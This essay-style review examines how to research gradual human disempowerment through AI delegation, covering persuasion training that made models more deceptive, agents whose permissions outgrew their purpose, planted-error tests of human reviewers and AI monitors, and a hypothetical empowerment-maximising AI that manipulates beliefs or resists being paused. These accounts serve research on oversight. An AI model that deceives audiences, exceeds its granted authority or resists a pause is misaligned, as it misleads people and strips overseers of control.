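*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines more closely what competition does to the models themselves. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience in three settings: selling products, campaigning for election and attracting attention on social media. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by a third model, chose the one they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then trained the seller on the winning pitch and, in one version, on the customers' reasons as well. They repeated the process with election candidates and news stories.

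Another model checked the results for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives the figures for the version that included the audience's reasons. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of contests against the version before training.

| Setting and model | Gain in contests won | False or misleading content before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
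| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more deceptive as it became more successful, despite instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The paper's summary reports relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is accurate but represents a rise from under 2% of posts to under 5%. Some of the figures the summary pairs, such as a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, also come from different training methods or models.

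El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages increased again. Election disinformation did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly. Competition therefore increased some kinds of bad behaviour with both audiences, but its effect on other kinds depended on the audience.

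El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had predicted 55.9%. The two figures are close, but they measure only how persuasive the pitches were. Real customers can look up a product or return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that such customers might punish false claims, which would weaken the incentive to make them.

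The experiment supports one step in the argument about cumulative delegation, that competitive pressure can erode a safeguard nobody meant to remove. But the failure was in the model, where ordinary methods can find and perhaps fix it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence even when the models remain honest. A closer test of that worry would let competing firms choose how much human review to keep, and record whether those that kept the most lost their customers.

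### Records of real use

Researchers can avoid the problem of realism by studying what people already do with AI. The largest such study is *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer website from one week in December 2025. Software screened the conversations and then rated them, so the researchers could look for patterns without reading people's messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level severity scale.

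The study rated the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the person values or does next. In 0.076% of conversations, the AI risked severely distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe cases of users handing over personal decisions were rarer. Some users asked the AI to write every message to a romantic partner, word for word. In 0.018% of conversations, the software found signs that people had acted on the AI's guidance against their own values. One user sent an AI-drafted message and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". That figure is probably too low, because people who regret such a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

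These rates are low, but the study measured something other than cumulative delegation. Its screening removed purely technical uses, and its scale gives the lowest rating to help with technical or low-stakes tasks. An official's request for a draft of routine guidance would usually get that rating. The study also doesn't count a lost skill as disempowerment if the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values.

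Even without these exclusions, conversations would be the wrong unit to study. If 1,000 officials at a ministry each ask for a draft every day, the transcripts will contain many helpful replies. Whether the ministry could write its own guidance again depends on who used to do that work, whether those people have left, and who has the authority to cancel the system, none of which appears in a conversation. Privacy rules also limited the study to single transcripts, so it couldn't follow one person from week to week, let alone one department.

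The researchers looked for a trend over time in a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, because the mix of users who leave feedback may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so an institution that waited for complaints might never hear about the problem.

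The study's list of authors is evidence for the view that there is nothing to test. It includes Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and take the institutional problem very seriously. They had access to a huge collection of data, but the study focuses on individuals' situations instead because, as it explains, these are tractable to investigate.

Incident records bear more directly on the transfer of authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes 44 cases in which an agent's permission outlasted or outgrew its original purpose. In the 16 cases with less autonomous agents, the agent typically disclosed material that its permission no longer covered or had never covered. In the other 28, more autonomous agents carried old access and authority into new tasks.

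In the first group, the user had granted nothing further. This would be a problem for the agency with the 5% rule, because a running total of approved changes would miss any authority that spread without approval. Incident records can show that authority spreads this way, but not how often, because they leave out cases in which nothing went wrong, and cumulative delegation could continue for years without an incident.

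### One organisation as it delegates

The most direct approach would be to follow one organisation over time. AI developers are an obvious choice because they delegate quickly and keep detailed records. For instance, a developer could count how many research tasks its AI agents complete without help.

The success rate, meaning the share of delegated tasks completed without help, could mislead because the number of tasks can also change. Suppose the rate doubles from 20% to 40% in six months, while the number of tasks researchers hand over each month grows from 100 to 1,000. The number completed without help would then rise twentyfold, from 20 a month to 400. The rate could also rise while delegation fell, if researchers became choosier about what they handed over.

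The developer could instead count the code changes that still need a person. This would come closer to measuring human involvement, but it would count a person who redesigns a change the same as a person who adds one line.

Neither figure would show whether staff could do the work again without AI, or whether they still choose which research to pursue. A research director may delegate thousands of coding tasks and remain in charge of the laboratory.

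An organisation could find out much more if it treated delegation as an experiment. It could introduce AI systems in one office after another, in random order, so that those still waiting served as a comparison. Every few months, some offices could switch a system off for a week and see whether staff could complete the work and correct the system's earlier decisions. Hospitals and ministries often introduce software in stages anyway, so the extra cost might be modest. Researchers would still have to agree on what to measure, and developers may have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

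This would answer much of the objection that nobody can rerun a ministry's history, because the later offices would show roughly what would have happened without the change. It wouldn't capture competition between institutions, since a firm could pass every such test and still lose its market to a rival that never ran one. AI developers are also unusual organisations, because their staff understand the systems better than almost anyone and can often check code by running it, while a ministry can't check housing guidance that way.

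### A result that would settle the matter

Each of these test objects captures part of the problem, so the view that there is nothing to test is wrong. A more defensible version is that nobody knows whether results from small settings apply to real institutions. Researchers could test that version by checking whether an effect found in a small setting predicts one in a real institution.

One candidate is the tipping point between recovery and dependence in Huang and Vishnoi's model. Researchers could look for such a point in small teams that work with AI for several months, and check that it persists both when the AI model changes and when the instructions do. They could then publish a prediction for an agency that is about to introduce similar systems office by office. After a year, the agency would switch the systems off for a week. If the offices above the predicted point struggled and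 those below it coped, other researchers would have good reason to test at least this part of the problem on small teams.

El and Zou's test on real customers is a modest precedent, since their simulation predicted people's preferences to within a percentage point. But it predicted a single choice between two advertisements, whereas an institution's ability to take back its work depends on many people over a long time. If several careful predictions of this kind failed, the case that there is nothing to test would be much stronger than it is now, when hardly anyone has tried to make them.

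## The view that success cannot be measured

On this view, technical researchers avoid cumulative delegation because their field relies on scores to measure progress, and this problem doesn't have one. Suppose a ministry introduces AI systems in one office after another so that researchers can compare the offices. The researchers would still need a measure of how much influence each office has kept over its own work. Without it, a team with a better way of delegating can't prove that its method is better, and other teams can't prove that they have improved on it.

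### How a score organises research

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score that lets researchers compare methods with much less argument. A student and a large company can try different approaches, and the score shows which worked better even if nobody understands why.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's aim by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By July the record was 7.8%, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC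 Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2, a later version of Astra, at 100%, probably with more helpful software than the standard setup.

The benchmark gave developers a target and let everyone else watch them approach it, though it didn't cause all of this progress, because AI models were improving at many things during these months. Earlier versions also attracted outsiders. A 2020 competition with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams, and one in 2025 drew 1,455 teams and 90 papers. By comparison, the agendas nearest to cumulative delegation have 10 to 25 people working on them. The score also influenced how the teams worked. The 2020 winner used a program that searched through combinations of hand-written steps, and that approach dominated for the next three years.

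The foundation had to do a lot of work to make the score trustworthy. It keeps the official scoring games private so that developers can't rehearse them, and it tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves a person needs. It also had to define intelligence, a word people have long argued over. Its definition, which it calls an "opinionated decision", is based on how few actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game.

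Cumulative delegation has no score for success, and there are four obstacles to creating one. People disagree about what human influence is. Some delegation is good, so less of it isn't always better. The outcome arrives years later. And an institution can score well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly, while the real quantity falls.

### No agreed definition of influence

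*Reframing AI Loss of Control* compares several accounts of what people might lose. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Bales (2024) separated incapacitation, in which AI systems undermine people's power to get what they want, from disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. In a hypothetical town where AI systems give residents good homes and short hospital queues but also write every long-term plan, the residents haven't been incapacitated, since they can get most of what they want, but they may well have been disenfranchised. The town would get a high score if the measure were based on incapacitation and a failing score if it were based on disenfranchisement.

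*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes seven proposed indicators of lost control, including deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without authorisation. The agency with thirty obedient systems would show none of them.

Mathematical definitions also have to leave things out. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a measure of human power from how well each person can attain their goals, and proposes that AI systems try to increase it. But the analysis doesn't cover people's ability to influence one another, for example by voting, striking or lobbying.

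Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, try to account for the fact that some decisions matter more than others. They give each person, institution or AI system $i$ a quantity of control:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lambda_i\,\iota_i\,\rho_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how many decisions it makes in a given time, $\iota_i$ is their average impact, $\rho_i$ is how many places each decision reaches, and $\phi_i$ is the fraction that take effect and that no one else can reverse in practice. Whoever has the largest total is effectively in charge.

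Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a month, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and 90% of them are final. Its total is 900. A minister makes two decisions a month, both final and also with a reach of 1. If each has an impact of 400, the minister's total is 800 and the AI system is in charge, but if each has an impact of 500, the total is 1,000 and the minister is in charge. The result depends on the impact assigned to the minister's decisions, which nobody knows how to measure. Shu and Wei leave putting real numbers into the formula to later work.

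The problem remains even in work limited to military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

Even so, the missing definition is probably the least serious of the four obstacles. Intelligence had no agreed definition either, but the ARC Prize Foundation picked one and built a test around it. A research group could likewise define and test people's practical ability to set, contest and reverse decisions, as long as it stated what its definition left out.

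### Less delegation is not always better

On ARC-AGI-3 a higher score is always better. That would not be true of a delegation benchmark that scored offices by the share of decisions their staff made, because an office could raise its score by getting rid of its computers.

A hypothetical benefits office has ten officials who together work 1,500 hours a month. They process 6,000 changes of address at 12 minutes each, which takes 1,200 hours, and spend the other 300 hours on 300 appeals. The office then gives the address changes to an AI system. The officials now make only about 5% of the decisions, but they can spend five hours on each appeal instead of one. Most people would say the office has gained control over the part of its work that matters.

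Kulveit and colleagues include among their open research questions how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also ask where the tipping points are beyond which human influence is critically compromised. An office would need to know where these points are to decide how much delegation is too much.

Researchers could partly avoid the question by reporting the quality of the service and how much of the work staff could take back as separate numbers. These often conflict, because an office has to pay to keep people trained in work they no longer do. Nobody can say what the right balance is in general, but a method that improved one number without lowering the other would be an advance whatever the balance.

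### The outcome arrives years later

A developer who changes a model can rerun ARC-AGI-3 to see whether the change helped, but an agency that delegates too much may not find out until a decade later, when it tries to reverse a policy and can't.

Doctors deal with this sort of delay by watching for early signs. They treat high blood pressure because long-term studies linked it to strokes. Nobody has followed many institutions through years of delegation to AI to learn which early signs came before a loss of influence, so any sign researchers choose today is partly a guess.

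The usual signs of success may even be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state that replaced its officials with AI systems might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Anyone who judged it on those figures would recommend delegating more to AI. Fujimoto and Benz warn that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority, and suggest studies that follow the same organisations over time.

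People can also have influence that they rarely use. Fujimoto and Benz recount how, in September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning on to his superiors. He correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Someone reading a log of his previous shifts probably could not have predicted that he would overrule the system. Researchers who want to know whether officials can still say no may have to create a situation that calls for it.

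### Two offices and a misleading proxy

Suppose two offices each handle 100 cases a month with the same AI system. In office A, people decide 20 cases themselves, and the AI decides the other 80, which staff then review. In office B, the AI recommends an answer in every case and an official signs all 100. A researcher secretly plants errors among the AI's answers in both offices. Staff overturn 80% of the planted errors in office A and 5% in office B.

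| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases that an official decides or signs | 20 | 100 |
| Planted errors that staff overturn | 80% | 5% |
| AI errors that survive review, if the AI gets 10% of its cases wrong and staff catch real errors as often as planted ones | 1.6 | 9.5 |

Office B ranks first, with a perfect score, if the ministry counts signatures, but office A ranks first if the ministry uses planted errors. The planted errors are the better guide, since office B's officials hardly affect what happens to anyone. If the ministry rewards offices for signatures, office A's manager has a reason to copy office B. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

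Another obvious proxy is how often people overrule the AI, which Shu and Wei suggest measuring in software operations. Many offices could get this figure from their existing records, but it is hard to interpret. Staff would overrule an AI 1% of the time if it were wrong in 1% of cases and they caught every error, but also if it were wrong in 20% of cases and they caught one error in twenty. Shu and Wei also warn that a person who merely ratifies a machine's decisions under time pressure doesn't keep real control.

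Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the researcher knows how many there are. But an office could still game the test by rejecting everything. The researcher therefore also needs to record how often staff overturn sound answers, and subtract:

$$J = h - f$$

where $h$ is the share of planted errors that staff overturn and $f$ is the share of sound answers that they overturn. An office that rejects everything scores $1 - 1 = 0$. If staff in both offices overturn 5% of sound answers, office A scores 0.75 and office B scores 0. Office B's officials would then be just as likely to overturn a sound answer as a planted error, so their reviews would add nothing.

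Even a carefully protected benchmark can go wrong in this way. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that models learned to exploit the first two versions of its test, perhaps by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, although nobody had told it the numbering or named the benchmark. Scores also depend on the setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its private reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is about this gap. An office's score would presumably depend just as much on its conditions, such as whether reviewers had one minute per case or ten.

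The problem could be worse if an AI system were trying to raise the measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes a system that tries to increase a measure of human power. The system behaves well in many ways, but it may also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it. Either action would raise people's measured power while leaving them, in an important sense, with less power.

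### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. They acknowledge that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging how well these systems serve people, and they give no figures for the new measures.

For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. A statistical agency would have to separate what a firm earns through AI from what it earns through its staff, buildings and brand, which ordinary company accounts don't do. The paper also proposes tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which companies could find in their payment records, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. That fraction is especially difficult to measure because a board that always followed its AI adviser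 would still record every decision as its own. Labour's share of GDP has long been recorded, but it could hold steady while managers handed over their decisions, as long as they kept drawing their salaries.

The cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content made by people rather than AI systems, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Publishers and online platforms would have to record where their content came from, while surveys could cover relationships. Some relevant data exist. *Who's in Charge?*, for example, found users who treated the AI as an authority figure. Kulveit and colleagues also want to test whether AI systems can sway people's emotions, write persuasively and invent new ideologies. El and Zou's comparison of sales pitches measured a small part of this.

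In politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Laws are public, so anyone could calculate this now and compare it with many past decades. But the proxy could mislead in both directions. Laws grew longer well before AI, and an AI system could draft a short, clear law that no citizen had asked for. The role of AI in policing and security would be much harder to measure, since the agencies keep their methods secret.

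Kulveit and colleagues would also measure how effectively voting and other democratic mechanisms influence policy. Political scientists already do something similar when they compare what voters want with what legislatures pass. But these measurements could miss the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear most. A state that no longer needed its citizens might still give them what they wanted for years, and the results would look excellent until it stopped doing so.

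Douglas proposed combining indicators into a representative portfolio that would also account for whatever was important but hard to measure. He wanted people to work out how to forecast the indicators and act on them without triggering Goodhart's law. He also pointed out that governments might have reasons to reduce human influence, which is an argument against relying on figures that only a government can collect. He called developing the portfolio the project he most wished he could do himself, but said he was making no effort to do it. He didn't name the indicators, so nobody could yet collect the data.

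A portfolio of measures is harder to game than a single measure, but it matters how one combines them. If the ministry averages its two measures, office A gets 50% (from 20% and 80%) and office B gets 52.5% (from 100% and 5%), so the office with worthless reviews still comes first. If the ministry uses each office's weaker result, A comes first with 20%, and B gets 5%. Publishing the measures separately would be safer than either method.

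Douglas also suggested testing how well an AI system works with a person, which is much closer to an ordinary benchmark. Developers could then train their systems to do better on these tests. He noted that the tests are expensive because they need human participants. They also measure the quality of the joint work, which might be highest when the person approves everything, even as that person's skill declines.

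### Measures inside AI companies

The most detailed proposal is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which describes how AI developers are passing their own research to AI agents. The agents already carry out much of the work and check most of what other agents do. Next they may decide what to study and what to release. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and focuses mainly on the risk that an agent with the wrong goals could end up running the process. But most of its measures track whether people still make the decisions, which is worth knowing even if every agent is trustworthy.

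| Proposed measure | Data it needs | What companies have published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation level of each kind of research task, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy) | Records of who did each part of the work | Anthropic has given company-wide totals |
| Computing power that agents can use at their own discretion | Records of permissions and use | The paper cites no figures |
| Decisions reserved for people | A list from each company | Anthropic is considering a rule but hasn't said which decisions it would cover |
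| Planted flawed proposals that people reject | Secret tests of the staff who approve major decisions | Nothing |
| Planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers | Secret tests of the whole review process | Tests of the AI monitors only |
| Time from an agent's action to a repair | Logs of incidents | Details of individual incidents |
| Reserved decisions that an agent made anyway | Logs of incidents, and the list | No such count |

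Anthropic's totals show why Pistillo and colleagues want more detail. Between February and August 2026, the share of its AI research and development led by AI agents rose from under 1% to 26%. An agent "leads" when it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise it and approve the result. If four projects had 25 tasks each and agents led 25 of the 100, they might lead about six in each project, with people closely involved in all four, or all 25 in a single project, which would then run with very little human direction. Because the total would be 25% in both cases, Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to report each kind of task separately and to identify any line of research in which agents lead every task.

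Simpler counts have become less informative. Agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, so this share can't rise much further even if the company delegates a great deal more. The amount of human review is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the reviewed transcripts are at most one in a million of all those on the company's main internal platform. Reviewing 50 might be enough if the monitors reliably chose the right ones, but the count doesn't show whether they do.

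Planted flaws would help answer that question, and other industries already use them. American airport screeners see fake images of weapons on their X-ray machines, and medical laboratories have to test samples whose results the inspectors already know. Apollo Research has planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no company has published a comparable test of the people who review work after the monitors do. There is some reason to expect poor results, since Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

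They also caution that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test. A deeper limitation is that the tests rely on planting errors that everyone agrees are errors, such as a security hole in a piece of code. It is much harder to plant an error in a choice between two research programmes, where experts may disagree about which is better. The method therefore works better for reviewing other people's decisions than for setting goals, which is arguably the more important kind of influence.

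Response times would at least be easy to record. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started to look at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. Response times could also show when reviewers are overwhelmed. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to finish.

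The companies hold most of the data for these measures, and outsiders can't easily check what they choose to publish. Pistillo and colleagues note that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the most extensive independent assessment so far. They want a US government body to set a common standard for reporting. But some of what they ask for involves hardly any measurement, such as a list of the decisions a company reserves for people. A company could write that list in an afternoon, so the difficulty of measuring influence can't explain why it still isn't public.

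### Present influence and permanent loss

All of these measures describe how much influence people have now, or how well they use it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from the chance that people will lose their influence for good. They write $H_{\text{agency}}$ for present influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define a second quantity as a probability:

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(\text{no permanent loss of influence} \mid \text{a given hazardous process})$$

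People's present influence and their chance of recovering it later can vary independently. Suppose an agency signs a three-year contract that lets an AI system decide nearly everything, with no right to intervene before the contract ends. Its staff have little influence today, but if the agency keeps them in training and has another supplier ready, it has a good chance of recovering. At a second agency, officials still make most decisions and can change any rule they like, but the agency has stopped recruiting and most of its staff will retire within five years. A test that measured only present influence would rank the second agency higher.

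To estimate $H_{\text{agency}}$, researchers would need to find out which decisions people can contest and how that ability is spread among them. Sienicki and Sienicki leave both points open, and say their scale shows a direction but isn't calibrated. Estimating $Q_{\text{agency}}$ would be harder still. Insurers can work out the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but no society has permanently lost its influence to AI, so there are no comparable records. Researchers would have to rely on expert judgement, models, or proxies such as the number of trained staff and the time needed to change supplier. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical estimates, and nobody appears to have collected the data for any.

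### Starting with several imperfect measures

Economists began measuring national income with imperfect estimates. In 1934, Simon Kuznets presented the US Senate with estimates showing that national income had fallen by about half between 1929 and 1932. He warned against using the total to judge the nation's welfare. It left out unpaid housework, for instance, as GDP still does. Governments found such figures useful anyway, and economists have debated and revised them ever since. Researchers could likewise begin with measures based on planted errors, automation levels and staff training, publish the results, and improve the measures as their faults became clear.

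This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the definition has to come first, but Kuznets had two advantages. Prices gave him a common unit, so he could add coal to haircuts, whereas delegation researchers have no comparable way to work out how many parking permits equal one budget. Economies also turn up and down every few years, so economists had repeated chances to learn which indicators gave warning, while someone tracking delegation may not get even one chance before the loss is permanent.

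National accounts also differ from a benchmark because they describe how an economy is doing, not which of two economists has the better method. A government could use a set of indicators to see that its agencies were losing control, but machine-learning researchers might still have nothing to compete on. If those researchers stay away because they lack a target, better statistics alone won't attract them.

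Human review could have a proper benchmark fairly soon. Researchers would fix a set of cases, an AI system's answers and a number of planted errors, and keep some of the cases private. Other teams would design the screens, explanations and procedures that reviewers use, and the score would be $J$. A trial with 200 reviewers would cost about $23,000 at the rate ARC Prize paid its human testers, which was $115 for a 90-minute session, plus small bonuses. That is slightly less than the $26,000 it cost to run GPT-6 Astra once on the standard setup. Members of the public aren't officials, so the best designs would then need a trial in a real office.

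A benchmark like this would cover only review. That could become a problem if the benchmark succeeded, because teams would have good reason to keep improving the part of human influence that has right answers, just as the early ARC competitors spent three years refining one style of search. An office whose staff caught nearly every error in the AI's work could score highest on $J$ even if they no longer had any say in what the work was for.

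## The view that the problem belongs to no discipline

A good measure of human influence would be of little use without researchers whose jobs allow them to use it. On this view, few people do technical research on cumulative delegation because it requires combining machine learning, economics and political science, while universities hire, judge and promote people within a single discipline. 80,000 Hours lists all three fields as relevant backgrounds for work on gradual disempowerment, along with philosophy, history and sociology.

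### What each discipline supplies and omits

Machine-learning researchers can change the AI model that an agency uses, log everything it does and plant errors in its answers, but they have no theory of institutions. They usually model an agent that acts in an environment and collects rewards, which would make an agency's budget, its staff union and the minister who could shut it down all part of the environment. Douglas thinks the best case is probably a new subfield that would extend game theory to agents made up of smaller agents, as a state is made up of citizens. He expects the full version to be so hard that people may need AI systems to work it out.

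Economists have studied delegation for decades. In principal-agent theory, a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent with different aims and better information, and the problem is to find a contract that makes the agent serve the principal well. No contract can cover every situation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this limit to the alignment problem, because a developer can't specify the right reward for every situation either.

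Economists can also calculate how much accuracy is lost by keeping a human in control. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which several decision-makers handle a case in turn, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The fewest errors remain when the decision-maker with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors goes last. Suppose an AI system corrects 80% of the wrong answers it receives and spoils 4% of the right ones, a ratio of 20, while an official corrects 50% and spoils 5%, a ratio of 10. If 20% of cases start out wrong, 6.2% end up wrong when the AI system goes last and 8.2% when the official does. Keeping the final decision with a person adds two errors per 100 cases. The calculation leaves out what the agency loses by giving up that decision, such as the chance to reverse a policy ten years later.

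Some economic models produce something like gradual disempowerment. In one by Ely and Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh also describe, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers can't reliably spot the machines that copy themselves too fast, those machines take over, until the economy consists of machines making machines and people consume nothing.

Many models, though, leave out the part of the problem that most worries Kulveit and colleagues. Douglas complains that existing models often treat property rights and other "societal fundamentals" as axioms. Suppose people own 10% of an economy that AI makes 100 times larger. Their share would be worth ten times the entire old economy, but they would receive it only if courts and police kept enforcing their claims after the state no longer needed these people. A model that assumes enforcement can't show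 whether it would last.

The complaint doesn't fit every economist. Hadfield and Koh point out that trade presupposes property, contract and agency law, which people built for people, and they ask what AI agents would need instead. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, worries directly about political institutions. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who couldn't. Motors and electricity replaced muscle and helped create millions of networkers' jobs, and he thinks the resulting educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can do the networkers' jobs, so it may leave large organisations in the hands of fewer people.

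Myerson calls such predictions informed speculation, and he published them in his own newsletter. Economists' most visible concern is still employment. When hundreds of them called for urgent action on AI in July 2026, the headline of ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) was about economic effects and lost jobs.

Political science comes closest to the subject. Its researchers have long studied how elected politicians control agencies that know more than they do, for example by auditing an agency themselves or by waiting for citizens to complain. They also study states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes. Douglas suggests studying Norway, where citizens have kept their influence over the state despite its oil wealth. Understanding why might help people keep their influence over a state funded by AI revenue.

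But political scientists have few tools for studying models. If officials begin to overrule an AI system less often, researchers may learn from interviews that the officials trust it more, but they won't learn whether the latest update made the system more accurate or only more persuasive.

### One project in three departments

Suppose a team wants to study delegation at a public agency for two years by introducing an AI system to its offices in random order and occasionally switching it off. The team needs a machine-learning researcher to log and alter the system, an economist to design the comparison, and a political scientist to find out who can still change the agency's policy. All three are early in their university careers and would run into familiar academic customs.

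The machine-learning researcher is at a disadvantage in hiring even before the study begins. Departments hiring in AI look for papers at the main conferences, where her rivals may publish several a year, and she will have nothing to submit for two years. She gets a post anyway because of her earlier work. The project probably fails at peer review. One reviewer asks what is new about the method, since the team used a model that anyone can buy. Another wants to see the result on five more models, which would require studying five more agencies. If the paper never appears, the two years will count for little when she comes up for promotion.

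Computer scientists who work with other disciplines already describe reviews like these. In *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey about publishing interdisciplinary research in software engineering, 14 participants gave examples of reviewers who lacked expertise in the method or the topic. One recalled the objection that a study had interviewed too few experts, and another pointed out that qualitative research doesn't need hundreds of interviews. The survey includes only the authors' accounts, so it can't show how many of the rejections were mistaken.

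An economics department would probably hire the economist, because the random order of the offices makes the study's design strong. But reviewers would object to the outcome measure, because the team has no price for an agency's ability to take its work back. She could improve her chances by measuring cost per case, but then the paper would be about productivity. She might also struggle to get promoted, because economics departments give most weight to a few leading journals and little to machine-learning conferences, even selective ones.

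The political scientist would have the easiest time with the subject, and journals in his field regularly publish studies of a single agency. He is most likely to fail when he applies for jobs. A committee that wants a specialist in bureaucracy may hesitate over someone who spent two years studying software logs, and its members can't judge that half of his work. Journal reviewers would ask whether his findings apply to agencies in general or only to one version of one company's model, which the company may have withdrawn by the time the article appears. At promotion, colleagues may struggle to tell what he contributed to a paper with two coauthors from other fields.

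The team could protect itself by splitting the study into three papers, one on how well staff catch the AI system's errors, one on costs and one on the politics of the agency. All three might appear in good venues, but none would report how much of its work the agency could still take back from the AI system, which was the reason for the study.

### Evidence on funding, journals and careers

The best-known evidence that such work suffers a penalty is *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016). The study analysed all 18,476 proposals, including rejected ones, to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. The study converted these percentages into a score, $d$, using a measure that ecologists developed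 for biodiversity. The score runs from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mixture of very distant fields, so a project that joins biology and art scores higher than one that joins biochemistry and genetics.

$$P(\text{funding}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1.355 + 0.403\,d}}$$

According to this fitted curve, the chance of success falls from 20.5% at $d = 0$ to 14.7% at $d = 1$. The penalty remained when Bromham and colleagues accounted for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so the penalty seems to come from mixing subjects rather than from working together.

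Bromham and colleagues mention that a panel may be unable to judge every part of a mixed proposal, but also that mixed proposals may be less focused or, on average, worse, so the reviewers weren't necessarily unfair.

Journals treat interdisciplinary work less harshly. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) analyzes the review records of 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 science and technology journals. An increase of one standard deviation in the breadth of a manuscript's topic was associated with a chance of acceptance 1.2 percentage points lower, while the same increase in the breadth of its references was associated with a chance 0.9 points higher. Manuscripts with broad topics did no worse than others if their references were also broad, and interdisciplinary journals showed no penalty for broad topics.

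These effects are small, and a physics publisher's journals may be a poor guide to how a political science journal would treat the agency study. But Xiang and colleagues also cite research by Seeber and colleagues in which the penalty on grant proposals shrank when disciplinary panels weren't judging them. Together these findings suggest that the treatment of such work depends a good deal on who judges it, which a funder or an editor can change.

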